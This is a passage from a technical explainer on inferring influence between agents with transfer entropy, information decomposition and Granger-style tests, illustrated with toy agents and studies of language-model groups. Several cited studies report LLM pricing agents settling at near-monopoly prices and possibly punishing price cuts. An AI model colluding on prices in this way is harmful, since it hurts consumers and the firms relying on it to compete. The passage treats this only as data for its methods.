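Lizier and colleagues tested different history lengths on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own last state and those of its two neighbours. In some of these systems, patterns called gliders travel across a regularly repeating background, and the researchers expected transfer entropy to be highest where a glider passed. With one step of history, the gliders were no clearer in the scores than in a plain picture of the cells, but with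 six steps they stood out. With 16, the high scores narrowed to the gliders' leading edges, and a glider that stayed in one place no longer registered because each cell's own past predicted it.

Too short a history can also hide influence. Suppose Y tosses a fair coin each turn, and X reverses its verdict from two turns ago on heads and repeats it on tails. With one step of X's history, the transfer entropy is 0, because the coin doesn't help predict X's next verdict unless the verdict from two turns ago is known. With two steps, it is 1 bit. Lengthening the history can therefore raise or lower the transfer entropy. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) notes that conditioning on more of the past can never increase an entropy, but that transfer entropy is a difference between two entropies, and one may fall faster than the other.

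A longer history requires more data. With k past verdicts from X and one from Y, a log of 200 turns has on average 25 examples of each combination at k = 2, about three at k = 5 and fewer than one for every ten combinations at k = 10. With so few, counting methods tend to find influence where there is none. Lizier and colleagues could use 16 steps because they recorded 10,000 cells for 600 steps and, since all the cells followed the same rule, pooled the 6 million observations. Data from agents with the same model, instructions and role can also be pooled, provided that the agents behave alike. A longer history also reduces the number of usable rows, so a ten-round debate with a five-round history has only five per agent.

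A language model can in principle use a very long past. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe one as an autoregressive model (a model that predicts the next item in a sequence from earlier ones) whose order is the length of its context window, which can be around a million tokens. Five verdict labels capture very little of that history. But the window also limits how much history the model can use directly. Bai treats transfer entropy cut off at the context window as the practical counterpart of directed information over the whole text. Anything older can affect the agent only if memory, a file or another agent brings it back into the window.

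One way to choose k is to look at X alone. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines active information storage as the mutual information between an agent's past and its own next step,

A(k) = I(Xₜ₊₁; last k steps of X).

The analyst increases k until A(k) stops rising on held-out data. For the coarse price labels, A(1) is 0, A(2) is 1 bit and a third label adds nothing, so k = 2. Because this method doesn't use Y, the analyst can't use it to pick the length that happens to give the strongest link. The method fails for the agent that reverses its verdict from two turns ago. The coin makes X's verdicts look random on their own, so A(k) is 0 at every length and the analyst has no reason to increase k to 2, where the influence appears.

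It is therefore sensible to fix a main value of k in advance and to report scores for shorter and longer histories as well. The name of the result should also reflect that the history is cut off. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* calls its score a "predictive gain" because it comes from finite histories, finite data and a particular kind of predictor.

### When the control removes real influence

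A longer history can be worse even when there is enough data for it, unlike in the cases so far. This happens when two agents, X and Y, start with independent random positions and swap them on every turn. Changing Y's position would always change X's next one, so Y's influence on X is as strong as it could be.

With one step of X's history, the transfer entropy from Y to X is 1 bit, because X's next position is Y's current one and X's current position doesn't help predict it. With two steps it is 0, because Y's current position is the one X held a turn earlier, which X's history now includes.

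In the 2010 published version of *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko divide the uncertainty about an agent's next step into what its own past supplies (active information storage), what each source adds and what remains unpredictable. For the swapping agents, the three parts are 0, 1 and 0 bits at k = 1, and 1, 0 and 0 bits at k = 2, so the bit attributed to the source at k = 1 is counted as storage at k = 2. Choosing k by the rise in storage would therefore select k = 2 and give a transfer score of zero.

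The example is a variant of a more extreme one in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2008), where two nodes copy each other but always start in opposite states. X's current state then reveals Y's, so transfer entropy is 0 at every history length. The paper compares this pair with another in which each node ignores the other and reverses its own state every turn. The two pairs produce identical logs, so no statistic calculated from the logs can tell them apart. The paper's own measure, information flow, uses the probabilities that would result if someone intervened to set the source's state. It is 1 bit for the pair that copies and 0 for the pair that doesn't.

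| Behaviour | Does Y influence X? | Score without history (bits) | One step of history (bits) | Two steps of history (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start, accurate record | No | 0.198 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared start, X's past positions recorded wrongly one time in five | No | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.069 |
| Prices cycle in step, coarse labels | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y's coin decides whether X reverses its verdict from two turns ago | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
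| X and Y swap positions | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both the price cycle and the swap, transfer entropy from Y to X is 1 bit with one step of X's history and 0 with two, although Y never affects X in the price cycle and determines X's position on every turn in the swap. A score that vanishes as k grows may therefore have been false, or it may reflect real influence in which Y repeats X's own earlier words back to it.

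Lizier and Prokopenko found the same conflict in a larger system, a cellular automaton whose rule they knew. Its background repeats every four steps. A cell with only two states could not produce this pattern alone, so the cells depend on their neighbours to maintain it. With 16 steps of history, transfer entropy in the background was close to zero because each cell's past predicted its future, but information flow was about as high there as in the gliders. Averaged over the whole system and conditioned on the other neighbour, transfer entropy from the cell on the left was 0.193 bits with 16 steps of history and 0.521 bits with one step, compared with an information flow of 0.523 bits.

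From this they conclude that the right history depends on the question. Conditioning on a long history measures what the source adds that the target's past did not contain. To approximate causal effect when intervention is impossible, they recommend conditioning on the target's past states that directly affect its next step, "no more, no less", and on every other direct cause. The second recommendation is hard to follow for a cell or a neuron whose wiring is unknown, but saved contexts make it easier for language-model agents. Suppose X's context at each turn held Y's latest message but nothing X had written two turns earlier, and no memory carried that older position forward. X's older position could then reach X only through Y, so leaving it out of the history is justified and the 1-bit result is valid. More often, an agent can read its own earlier messages, and we cannot tell from the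 log alone whether X copied Y or returned to its own previous view. Replaying the turn with Y's message changed can distinguish between the two.

### Conditioning can also add information

Transfer entropy can credit Y with information that comes from Y and X's history together, so conditioning on X's history does not simply subtract X's contribution and leave Y's. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) make this argument in *Information Flows?*. One of their examples works like the agent that switches its verdict when Y's coin shows heads. Transfer entropy conditions on X's last verdict and credits Y with 1 bit, but conditioning on the coin instead would credit the whole bit to X's last verdict. Assigning the bit to either one is arbitrary because it depends on both.

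They describe this with a method called partial information decomposition, which splits what two inputs reveal about an outcome into four parts: what only the first reveals, what only the second reveals, what both reveal (redundancy), and what emerges only from the combination (synergy). Conditioning on X's past removes the redundancy but brings in the synergy, so

T(Y→X) = information unique to Y + synergy between Y and X's past.

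James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty but object to calling it a flow. They would reserve that word for the unique part, which had no generally accepted measure in 2015. The objection matters more for the claim that X got its opinion from Y than for the claim that Y makes any difference to X. The message "please reconsider" contains no verdict, but it can change X's verdict, whatever it was before, and most people would call that influence.

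*Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) splits transfer entropy into a part that depends on the target's current state and a part that does not, and applies the split to the heart and breathing rates that Schreiber had analysed. The state-independent part was consistent with zero in both directions, so all the transfer entropy depended on the target's state. The lagged mutual information came entirely from shared history or inputs. The two measures, which Schreiber had plotted side by side to compare them, therefore had no information in common. For agents, an analyst can do a simple version of this split by calculating transfer entropy separately for turns on which X was previously for the proposal and turns on which it was against. If Y's messages predict X's next position only when X was against, the average over all turns will understate how much Y matters on those turns.

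## Conditioning on other agents and shared inputs

Conditioning on a complete record of X's past removes false links caused by gaps in that record, but not those caused by outside variables. If X and Y read the same document or both listen to a third agent, Y's messages can predict X's next step even if X has never read them. Conditioning on the outside variable can remove this false link, but it can also hide real influence or create another false link, depending on how the variable is connected to the two agents.

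### A shared feed

Suppose a news feed shows the result of a new fair coin flip each turn. Agent Y reports the result at once, and agent X reports it one turn later. Each agent independently gets the result wrong 10% of the time. The feed is a common driver of both agents, and neither reads the other's reports.

X's report matches Y's report from the turn before if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. X's own past doesn't help to predict its next report, because every coin is new. So

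T(Y→X) = 1 − H(0.18) = 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits.

The score from X to Y is 0, because X's report of an old coin gives no information about the next one. The only difference between the agents is that Y reports sooner, but the result looks like one-way influence from Y to X.

Conditioning on the coin that X is reporting leaves H(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X's report. This uncertainty comes from X's own errors, and Y's report doesn't reduce it, so the score falls to 0.

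Conditioning on the feed works only if the feed enters the test at the right lag. X's report at turn t + 1 is about the coin from turn t, so conditioning on the coin from turn t + 1 leaves the score at 0.320 bits. The record of the feed also has to be accurate, just as the record of X's history had to be in the previous section. If the log records the coin wrongly one time in ten, 0.091 bits remain after conditioning. An analyst who replaces a shared document with a classifier's label for it, such as "good news", should likewise expect some of the score to remain.

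### A relay

In another arrangement, Y tosses a coin each turn, a third agent W repeats Y's toss one turn later, and X repeats W's report one turn after that. W and X each err 10% of the time, and X never reads Y. X's report matches Y's toss from two turns earlier with probability 0.82, so a test that includes two turns of Y's history again gives 0.320 bits. A test with only one turn gives 0, because the toss takes two turns to reach X. Conditioning the two-turn test on W's last report reduces the 0.320 bits to 0.

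These are the same scores as for the shared feed, but here Y does influence X. Changing Y's toss would change what W passes on and therefore what X reports, whereas changing Y's report of the feed would have no effect on X. The exposure graph distinguishes the two cases because it shows Y reading the feed in the first and W reading Y in the second.

Whether to condition on a relay therefore depends on the question. A conditioned score of 0 correctly shows that X does not respond directly to Y's messages, but it misses Y's influence through the relay, so it can't be used to conclude that X would have said the same thing if Y had said something different. A developer who wants to know which agent started a false claim should leave the relays out of the conditioning set.

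*Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (Sun and Bollt, 2015) simulated a relay of three chaotic oscillators, each pulled towards the one before it. Transfer entropy from the first oscillator to the third was positive, but it was close to zero after conditioning on the second.

They also found a false link where no route led from the source to the target. The swapping agents from the previous section show how this can happen. X and Y exchange positions every turn, and a third agent V copies X but never sends anything to anyone. With one step of X's history, the transfer entropy from V to X is 1 bit, because V's current position is the one X held a turn ago, and X will get that position back from Y on the next turn. Conditioning on Y reduces the transfer entropy to zero.

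### Conditional transfer entropy

The general form of these calculations is conditional transfer entropy. Write Z⁻ for the past of everything else in the conditioning set, up to the moment when the system assembled X's context. Then

T(Y→X | Z) = I(Xₜ₊₁; Y⁻ | X⁻, Z⁻) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | X⁻, Z⁻) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | X⁻, Y⁻, Z⁻).

Conditional transfer entropy from Y to X given Z is the average number of bits that Y's past adds about X's next step when the pasts of X and Z are already known. The equivalent step in a Granger test is to add Z's past values to both regressions before comparing their error variances.

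Conditioning on every other agent would deal with all the examples so far, but it requires a lot of data. With ten agents and two possible verdicts each, one past step per agent already gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible joint histories. In *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion*, Sattari, Basak and colleagues (2020) note that this number grows exponentially with the number of agents and conclude that conditioning on even a few others is usually not feasible. An analyst therefore needs a way to choose a smaller set of agents to condition on.

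### Choosing the conditioning set

The exposure graph shortens the list to items that reached X's context. If the list is still too long, Sun and Bollt's causation entropy can be used to select from it. Like transfer entropy, causation entropy is a conditional mutual information, but its conditioning set need not include X's own past. X's past is another candidate, included only if it helps predict X.

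Sun, Taylor and Bollt (2014), in *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy*, give a procedure with two stages:

1. Start with an empty set. Calculate how many bits each candidate adds about X's next step, given what is already in the set, and put the best candidate in. Repeat until no candidate adds anything.
2. Calculate what each member of the set adds given all the other members, and remove any member that adds nothing.

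In the shared-feed example, the coin on the feed provides 0.531 bits about X's next report, Y provides 0.320 and X's past provides 0. The procedure therefore selects the coin first. No other variable then adds information, so the procedure correctly finds that X depends only on the feed.

The second stage is needed because the best single predictor may not be a direct cause. Suppose X gives verdicts on two applicants each turn, copying agent A's coin for one and agent B's coin for the other. A fourth agent, W, sees both coins and reports both, with an independent 10% chance of error on each. W's report provides 2 × 0.531 = 1.062 bits about X's next pair of verdicts, while A and B provide 1 bit each. W therefore enters the set first, followed by A and B. W adds nothing once A and B are in the set, so the second stage removes it.

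Sun and colleagues prove that the procedure finds exactly the direct causes under three assumptions:

- The next state of the system depends only on its current state, by rules that stay the same. (The current state can include several past steps.)
- Once the direct causes of X are in the set, nothing else in the system helps to predict X.
- Every direct cause makes a detectable difference to the prediction, whichever other causes are already in the set.

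An unlogged document that both agents read would break the second assumption, and two cases below break the third.

The proof also assumes exact scores. Scores estimated from a finite log are almost never exactly zero, so the analyst needs a statistical test to decide when a candidate "adds nothing". *CausationEntropy* (2026), a Python package for this method, reports a p-value with every link it finds.

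In simulations of random networks, Sun and colleagues found that the amount of data needed depended strongly on how densely the nodes were linked, but not necessarily on the number of nodes. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) likewise notes that the conditioning set stays fairly small in sparse networks. The method is therefore better suited to a pipeline where each agent reads one or two others than to a debate where every agent reads all the others.

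### What to leave out

Conditioning on some variables creates a false link between two agents, so including as many variables as the data allow is not always safest. These variables are usually common effects, meaning things that both agents influence.

Suppose Y tosses a fair coin, and X then tosses its own without seeing Y's result. A moderator reads both results and posts "match" or "no match". Y's result alone gives no information about X's, but together with the moderator's post it determines X's. For example, if the post is "match" and Y has heads, X must have heads. Conditioning on the post therefore raises the score from 0 to 1 bit, although neither agent influences the other.

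This mistake is easy to make in a table with one row per round, because the moderator's post is in the same row as the messages it summarises and looks like a shared input. Ending each row when X's context was complete excludes the post.

Selecting runs by their outcome has the same effect as conditioning on that outcome. If an analyst keeps only the debates that ended in agreement, Y's final verdict will predict X's perfectly in the remaining data, even if both agents chose their verdicts independently and at random.

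A common effect can also occur before X's next step, so conditioning only on earlier events isn't a complete safeguard. Suppose X tells the moderator which way it leans in a private message that the log omits. The moderator posts whether that leaning matches Y's public vote, and X then votes as it leaned, without reading the post or Y's vote. Conditioning on the post again gives 1 bit from Y to X, because X's leaning can be worked out from the post and Y's vote together. Adding the private message to X's history brings the score back to 0.

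If Y writes notes in a shared file that X later opens, the file relays Y's notes to X, and the rest of its contents are a common driver of both agents. Conditioning on the whole file would remove Y's influence along with the shared information. If the log identifies the author of each passage, the analyst can condition only on the passages that Y didn't write.

### When pairwise and conditioned scores both mislead

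Neither a pairwise test nor a fully conditioned one is reliable when two sources act on the same target, even with the right variables. Suppose reviewers A and B each send X a verdict on a job application, and each verdict is "accept" half the time.

If A and B always send identical verdicts and X copies them, each reviewer has a pairwise score of 1 bit but a score of 0 when conditioned on the other reviewer. An analyst relying on the conditioned test would conclude that neither reviewer influences X, even though X copies both.

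Now suppose the reviewers decide independently, and X sends the application to a human whenever they disagree, which is an exclusive-or rule. X escalates half the applications whatever A's verdict is, and the same is true of B's, so each reviewer's pairwise score is 0 and the pairwise test misses both links this time. Each reviewer's score is 1 bit when conditioned on the other reviewer.

In both cases, one of the tests gives 1 bit to each reviewer, or 2 bits in total, although X's decision contains only 1 bit. A joint score, which treats the reviewers as a single source, gives the correct total:

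T(A, B→X) = I(Xₜ₊₁; A⁻, B⁻ | X⁻) = 1 bit.

In an intermediate case, X accepts an application only when both independent reviewers accept. Each reviewer then has a pairwise score of 0.311 bits and a conditioned score of 0.5 bits, and the joint score is 0.811 bits.

Causation entropy has the same problem, because both extreme cases break the third assumption. With identical reviewers, the procedure selects one arbitrarily, and the other then adds nothing. With the escalation rule, no candidate adds anything by itself, so the procedure stops with an empty set. Testing pairs of candidates as well as single ones at the start would detect the escalation rule, but it would require many more tests.

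| Arrangement | Pairwise score, Y→X (bits) | Conditioned on Z (bits) | Y and Z jointly (bits) | Would changing only Y's message change X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y and X both report a feed, Z | 0.320 | 0 | 0.531 | No |
| Y reaches X through a relay, Z | 0.320 | 0 | 0.531 | Yes |
| Y and Z send identical verdicts, which X copies | 1 | 0 | 1 | Only if X follows Y's copy |
| X escalates when Y and Z disagree | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
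| X accepts only if Y and Z both accept | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.811 | When Z accepts |
| Z reports whether Y's and X's coins match | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

The feed and the relay have the same three scores as each other, and so do the escalation rule and the common effect. To distinguish the cases within each pair, one has to know which agent read what, and when.

### Redundancy and synergy

The previous section used partial information decomposition to divide information between Y and X's own past. It can also divide information between two sources. Leaving X's past aside for simplicity, and writing R for redundancy, S for synergy and U for the part unique to each source,

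pairwise score of A = U(A) + R

conditioned score of A = U(A) + S

joint score = U(A) + U(B) + R + S.

The identical verdicts are an example of pure redundancy, and the escalation rule is an example of pure synergy. Pairwise scores count redundancy once for each source, and conditioned scores count synergy once for each source, so the sum of either type of score can exceed the joint score.

The conditioned score minus the pairwise score equals S − R, so an analyst can tell whether S or R is larger without calculating each one separately. The difference is −1 bit for the identical verdicts, +1 bit for the escalation rule and +0.189 bits when both reviewers must accept.

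Separating all four parts is harder because there are only three independent equations for four unknowns. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common solution, which sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two pairwise scores. When both reviewers must accept, this gives a redundancy of 0.311 bits, no unique information and a synergy of 0.5 bits. But the reviewers decide independently, and one could reasonably argue that independent sources have no redundancy. Each reviewer would then have 0.311 bits of unique information and the synergy would be 0.189 bits, values that also satisfy the equations.

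*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the many alternative measures that researchers have proposed. Riedl and Rosas consider none of them universally preferable, because some desirable properties are incompatible. The number of parts also grows so fast that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more variables, which rules it out for most groups of agents.

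James and colleagues use the word "flow" only for what a source provides alone. They also apply their critique to an exclusive-or of two independent sources. In their view, the pairwise scores of 0 underestimate the sources' influence, and the conditioned scores of 1 bit overestimate the flow, since neither source provides the bit alone.

They extend the criticism to network diagrams, in which each link joins two points. A diagram based on pairwise scores would show A, B and X as unconnected. One based on conditioned scores would show two arrows of 1 bit each, without showing that both represent the same bit. They suggest using a hypergraph, in which a single link can join three or more points, and argue that anyone who draws an ordinary network should first check that there are no such joint dependencies.

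The two arrows still correctly show whose messages matter, because changing either reviewer's verdict changes X's decision. The criticism applies more strongly to the numbers on the arrows. It would be a mistake to add them up or use them to rank agents by how much information each one supplied.

### Intrinsic, shared and synergistic flow

Sattari and colleagues try to separate the part of transfer entropy that does come from the source alone. They return to the two-agent case, where the competing inputs are Y's last step and X's own. Their central quantity, intrinsic mutual information, is

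J(Y→X) = the lowest value of I(Xₜ₊₁; Yₜ | X̄ₜ),

where X̄ₜ is any version of X's current state that the analyst has blurred by a random rule. With no blurring, the expression is transfer entropy with one step of history. With complete blurring, it is the mutual information at one lag. J can therefore never exceed either of them, and what is left over defines the other two kinds of flow:

shared flow = lagged mutual information − J

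synergistic flow = transfer entropy − J.

The idea comes from cryptography. J is an upper limit on the rate at which two people could agree on a secret key if one knew Y's current state, the other knew X's next state, and an eavesdropper knew X's current state.

Three pairs of agents from earlier sections illustrate intrinsic, shared and synergistic flow. When X copies Y's coin with 90% accuracy, all 0.531 bits are intrinsic. When X and Y alternate in step, their 1 bit of lagged mutual information is all shared. When X switches its verdict whenever Y's coin shows heads, the 1 bit of transfer entropy is all synergistic. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) uses similar examples and argues that only intrinsic flow can be attributed to the source.

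Sattari and colleagues tested the method on simulated particles that move at constant speed and turn towards the weighted average direction of their neighbours, with some random error. A leader influenced a follower, but not vice versa. When neither particle's next direction depended on its own current direction, the method correctly measured all the flow as intrinsic and running from leader to follower.

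If the leader tended to keep its direction, transfer entropy from follower to leader became positive, although no such influence existed, and the method classified some of this false flow as intrinsic. The follower's direction contained information about the leader's earlier directions, which a test with one step of history left out. When the leader was made to forget its direction on every other step to check this explanation, the false intrinsic flow disappeared, but some transfer entropy from follower to leader remained, all of it synergistic. The decomposition therefore doesn't correct for a history that is too short, which is a serious limitation for language-model agents that can reread a whole conversation.

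The method was more useful in larger groups, with one leader and up to 15 followers. As the group grew, the synergistic flow from the leader to any one follower shrank if the followers also influenced one another, but stayed about the same if they didn't. Measurements on a single pair therefore hinted at links elsewhere in the group, without the data that full conditioning would need. But the researchers already knew the rules of the simulation, and they leave to future work whether the three kinds of flow help tell leaders from followers.

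### Synergy in groups of language-model agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies information decomposition to groups of language-model agents. Each agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents exchange no messages and don't know the group's size or one another's guesses. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all the agents adjust the same way, the sum tends to swing back and forth past the target, so they need to respond differently from one another.

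The main experiment used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. The plain condition gave only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. The persona condition also gave each agent a name, a job and a personality. The theory-of-mind condition added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess.

Riedl coded each guess as high or low relative to an equal share of the target, and then used two main tests. One calculates, for each of the 45 pairs in a group, the synergy between the two agents' current guesses about their joint next state, and takes the median. The other asks whether the group's total error V predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses do when their contributions are added up:

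S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

The pairwise test was significant in about 32% of groups (37% in the plain condition, 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind instruction). The test on the group's error was significant in only about 3.5% of groups, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl's evidence for synergy on that test therefore comes from pooled results. After a correction for bias, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions (p = 0.02 with the theory-of-mind instruction and far lower in the other two).

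The results of the pairwise test also depended on the coding and the baseline. When Riedl used three levels instead of two and removed linear time trends, the plain and persona groups showed synergy but the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.991). When the baseline was a simulated group that searched by halving without coordinating, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this baseline stricter.

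A third measure, how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error, separated the conditions more clearly. It was near zero in the plain and persona conditions and clearly positive with the theory-of-mind instruction (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). But three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than the best pair's guesses did, so Riedl attributes the stability of these groups to alignment between pairs of agents. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014).

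Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the experiment can show that a prompt changes how a group behaves, but not which agent influences which. The pairwise test takes both agents' current guesses as sources and both agents' next guesses as the target, so swapping the agents doesn't change the score.

A positive synergy score doesn't require interaction. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each keeps its own position with probability 0.9. Transfer entropy is 0 in both directions. Each agent's current position provides 0.531 bits about the pair's joint next state, and the two together provide 1.062 bits. Both redundancy measures that Riedl uses set the redundancy at 0.531 bits, although the agents are independent, so the synergy is also 0.531 bits. Riedl's shuffled data and baselines are meant to exclude explanations like this one, so it matters that the results changed with the baseline.

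Conditional transfer entropy wouldn't identify an influencer in this game either. An agent's prompt contains its own guesses and the group feedback, but nothing else about the other agents' behaviour. Given that prompt, the other agents' guesses can't improve the prediction of its next guess, so the conditioned score is 0 for all 90 ordered pairs. Yet any agent can change what all the others guess next by tipping the sum from too low to too high. The agents influence one another only through the feedback, so conditioning on it removes that influence from the score.

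## Granger regressions on prices, opinions and coded statements

The scores in the last three sections came from invented agents whose probabilities we know exactly. With a real log, an analyst has to estimate how well the past predicts the target's next step. When agents produce numbers, such as prices or opinion scores, linear regression is the simplest way to make that estimate.

### The F-test step by step

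Suppose two agents, X and Y, each set a price in every round and see each other's price before the next one. To test whether Y's prices influence X's, the analyst does the following:

1. Choose the number of lags, meaning how many past rounds to include. Here it is two.
2. Regress X's price on a constant and X's own last two prices, and add up the squared errors. Call the total RSS₀ (RSS stands for residual sum of squares).
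3. Add Y's last two prices, fit the regression again to the same rounds, and call the new total RSS₁.
4. Calculate

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁) / q] / [RSS₁ / (n − k)],

where q is the number of coefficients added for Y, n is the number of usable rounds and k is the number of coefficients in the larger regression, including the constant.

The comparison is necessary because adding Y's prices never increases the squared error, even if they are random numbers. F divides the improvement per added coefficient by the remaining error per spare observation. If Y's past prices don't improve the prediction, F is usually around 1.

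Suppose the log has 102 rounds. The first two serve only as lags, which leaves 100 usable observations. The squared errors add up to 50 without Y and 45 with Y, and the larger regression has five coefficients, so

F = (5/2) / (45/95) = 5.28.

If Y's past had no predictive value, an F at least this large would occur about 0.7% of the time (p ≈ 0.007). At the usual 5% threshold, the analyst concludes that Y Granger-causes X. Testing the opposite direction requires a new pair of regressions with Y's price as the outcome.

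If the log contains several runs, the regression needs a separate constant for each run. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran pairs of pricing agents and found that when one firm's average price was high in a run, the other's usually was too. In a regression with one constant for all runs, Y's price would help to predict X's simply by indicating whether prices in that run were high or low.

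### Why a small p-value does not mean a large influence

In the worked case, adding Y's prices to the regression cuts the squared error by 10%, from 50 to 45. If prices are in dollars, the typical error falls from 71 cents to 67 cents. For Gaussian data, transfer entropy is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the squared errors, which here is ½ ln(50/45) = 0.053 nats, or 0.076 bits per round. For comparison, transfer entropy was 0.531 bits for the agent that copied a coin with 90% accuracy.

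The p-value depends on the size of the log as well as the strength of the link. With 20 usable rounds, the same 10% reduction gives p = 0.45. With 10,000 rounds, a negligible reduction of 0.1%, or 0.0007 bits, gives p ≈ 0.007 again.

Even 0.076 bits is probably too high, because fitting two useless coefficients to 100 observations yields about 0.015 bits on average by chance.

Like transfer entropy, F doesn't show whether X follows Y or does the opposite, so the analyst should report the coefficients too. Garra describes a regression that Sara Fish and colleagues used on GPT-4 pricing agents:

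X's price = constant + γ (X's last price) + δ (Y's last price) + error,

with a separate constant for each firm in each run. If δ is 0.3, a $1 rise in Y's price predicts a 30-cent rise in X's next price, with X's own last price held fixed. Fish and colleagues found a positive δ and considered it consistent with agents punishing price cuts and rewarding increases. Simple imitation would also make δ positive.

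### Checking lags, trends and residuals

The exposure graph is the best guide to the number of lags. If an agent's prompt contains only last round's prices, older prices cannot directly affect its decision. But if the prompt contains a table of the last 20 rounds, two lags may be too few.

When the log doesn't settle the question, analysts often use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each extra coefficient:

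AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k.

A lower AIC is better. In the worked case, adding Y's two lags reduces the first term by 10.5 and increases the second by 4, so AIC favours including them. Choosing the lag length that gives the smallest p-value for Y would make false links more common than the p-value indicates.

Trends are a more serious problem. Suppose X and Y ignore each other and each sets prices that vary randomly around $2.00 with a standard deviation of 30 cents. Halfway through a 300-round run, a new instruction lowers both averages to $1.40. In a one-lag regression of X's price over the whole run, adding Y's last price reduces the error variance from 0.135 to 0.120, because it helps indicate which half of the run a round is in. F is about 37 and p is below 10⁻⁸, although neither agent influences the other.

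Giving the second half its own constant removes this false link. Another common remedy is to use the change in price between rounds instead of the price itself. Both can also hide real influence. If Y had started the price cut and X had followed, the fall to $1.40 would be the best evidence of Y's influence in the log, and a separate constant would absorb much of it.

The residuals (errors) of the larger regression also need checking. If successive residuals are correlated, the regression has probably left out part of X's history, and Y's lags may be substituting for it. If the residuals grow or shrink during the run, the usual p-value may be wrong. A plot of the residuals will also show whether a few rounds produced the whole result. In the worked case, the total reduction in squared error is 5. If X's price in one round was $2.30 from the forecast without Y and only 30 cents from the forecast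 with Y, that round alone would account for 5.2.

### Price links among competing agents

Lee and Park (2026) used F-tests in *Faithful yet Collusive* to find out which pricing agents responded to which. In each market, two or three firms sold similar products and set their prices simultaneously for 300 rounds. All the firms in a market ran the same language model. Each agent's prompt gave its own last price, its rivals' last prices and its cumulative profit. The study used nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several small open models. Gemma 9B took part only in the two-firm markets.

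For the three-firm markets, Lee and Park tested all six ordered pairs of firms in each run, with up to five lags chosen by AIC and a 5% threshold. They sorted the 48 runs, six for each of eight models, by the pattern of links:

| Pattern | Runs |
|---|---|
| All six links | 5 |
| "Star", with one firm influencing both others | 26 |
| Other combinations | 14 |
| No links | 3 |

All five runs with six links used GPT-5. In an example run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, only one of the six links was significant.

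The categories are not entirely reliable. Lee and Park define a star as one firm predicting both others, which requires two links, but they call the Sonnet run with one link a star. They attribute the three runs without links to Llama-3.1 8B, yet they report stars in 83% of that model's runs (five of six), which leaves at most one run without links.

With six tests at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false link is about 26% if the tests are independent and the analyst does not correct for testing many pairs. Chance could therefore plausibly explain a single link, but not six.

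Trends could also explain some of the links. In Lee and Park's example price paths, GPT-5's prices collapsed in a price war midway through the run and then recovered, while Llama's fell steadily to below cost. They report no check for stationarity. A price war may well involve real influence, since one firm's cut can provoke another's, but a shift that affects all three firms can also produce links in every direction.

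In Sonnet's example path, by contrast, prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. Once prices stop moving, an F-test has little variation from which to detect influence, so a missing link doesn't show that the agents would ignore a price change. GPT-5's larger number of links may partly reflect how much its prices moved.

The three-firm tests also leave out the third firm, which can be a common driver of the other two. Lee and Park argue that hidden common drivers are unlikely in their simulation because they logged everything the agents saw. This is a good argument, but the pairwise regressions use only part of the logged data. Adding the third firm's last price would largely solve the problem, and 300 rounds are enough to estimate the extra coefficient.

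A price leader is especially easy for a Granger test to miss. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) looked for leaders by changing which models shared a four-firm market. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, earned a larger share of the possible monopoly profit than the single-model markets they were built from. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. A Granger test could miss a firm this steady, even if rivals set their prices by it. Lee's comparison can detect the effect of having Gemini in the market, but not of any particular price.

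### PCMCI+ and the union of two methods

For the two-firm markets, Lee and Park also used PCMCI+, a method for finding links among several time series. Runge designed it for series whose values persist from one step to the next (*Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, 2020). Persistence makes independent series look related in short records and can hide real links.

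PCMCI+ works in three stages:

1. For each variable, start with every past value of every variable, up to a maximum lag, as a possible cause. Test each candidate while conditioning on a few of the strongest others, and remove those that add nothing. Repeat with more conditions.
2. Add possible links within the same time step. Test every remaining link again, conditioning on the surviving past causes of both the target and the source, and on different sets of same-step neighbours.
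3. Give each link a direction. Past values point to later ones. For same-step links, use the pattern of independence among the variables, and leave the direction open if the pattern doesn't determine it.

Stage 2 tests for momentary conditional independence, the MCI in PCMCI. (PC is an older method that Runge adapted.) To test a link from Y's last price to X's next one, it conditions on X's other causes, which removes the persistence in X, and on the causes of Y's last price, which removes the persistence in Y. A Granger test does not normally include the second adjustment, which reduces false links but can also make a real lagged link harder to detect.

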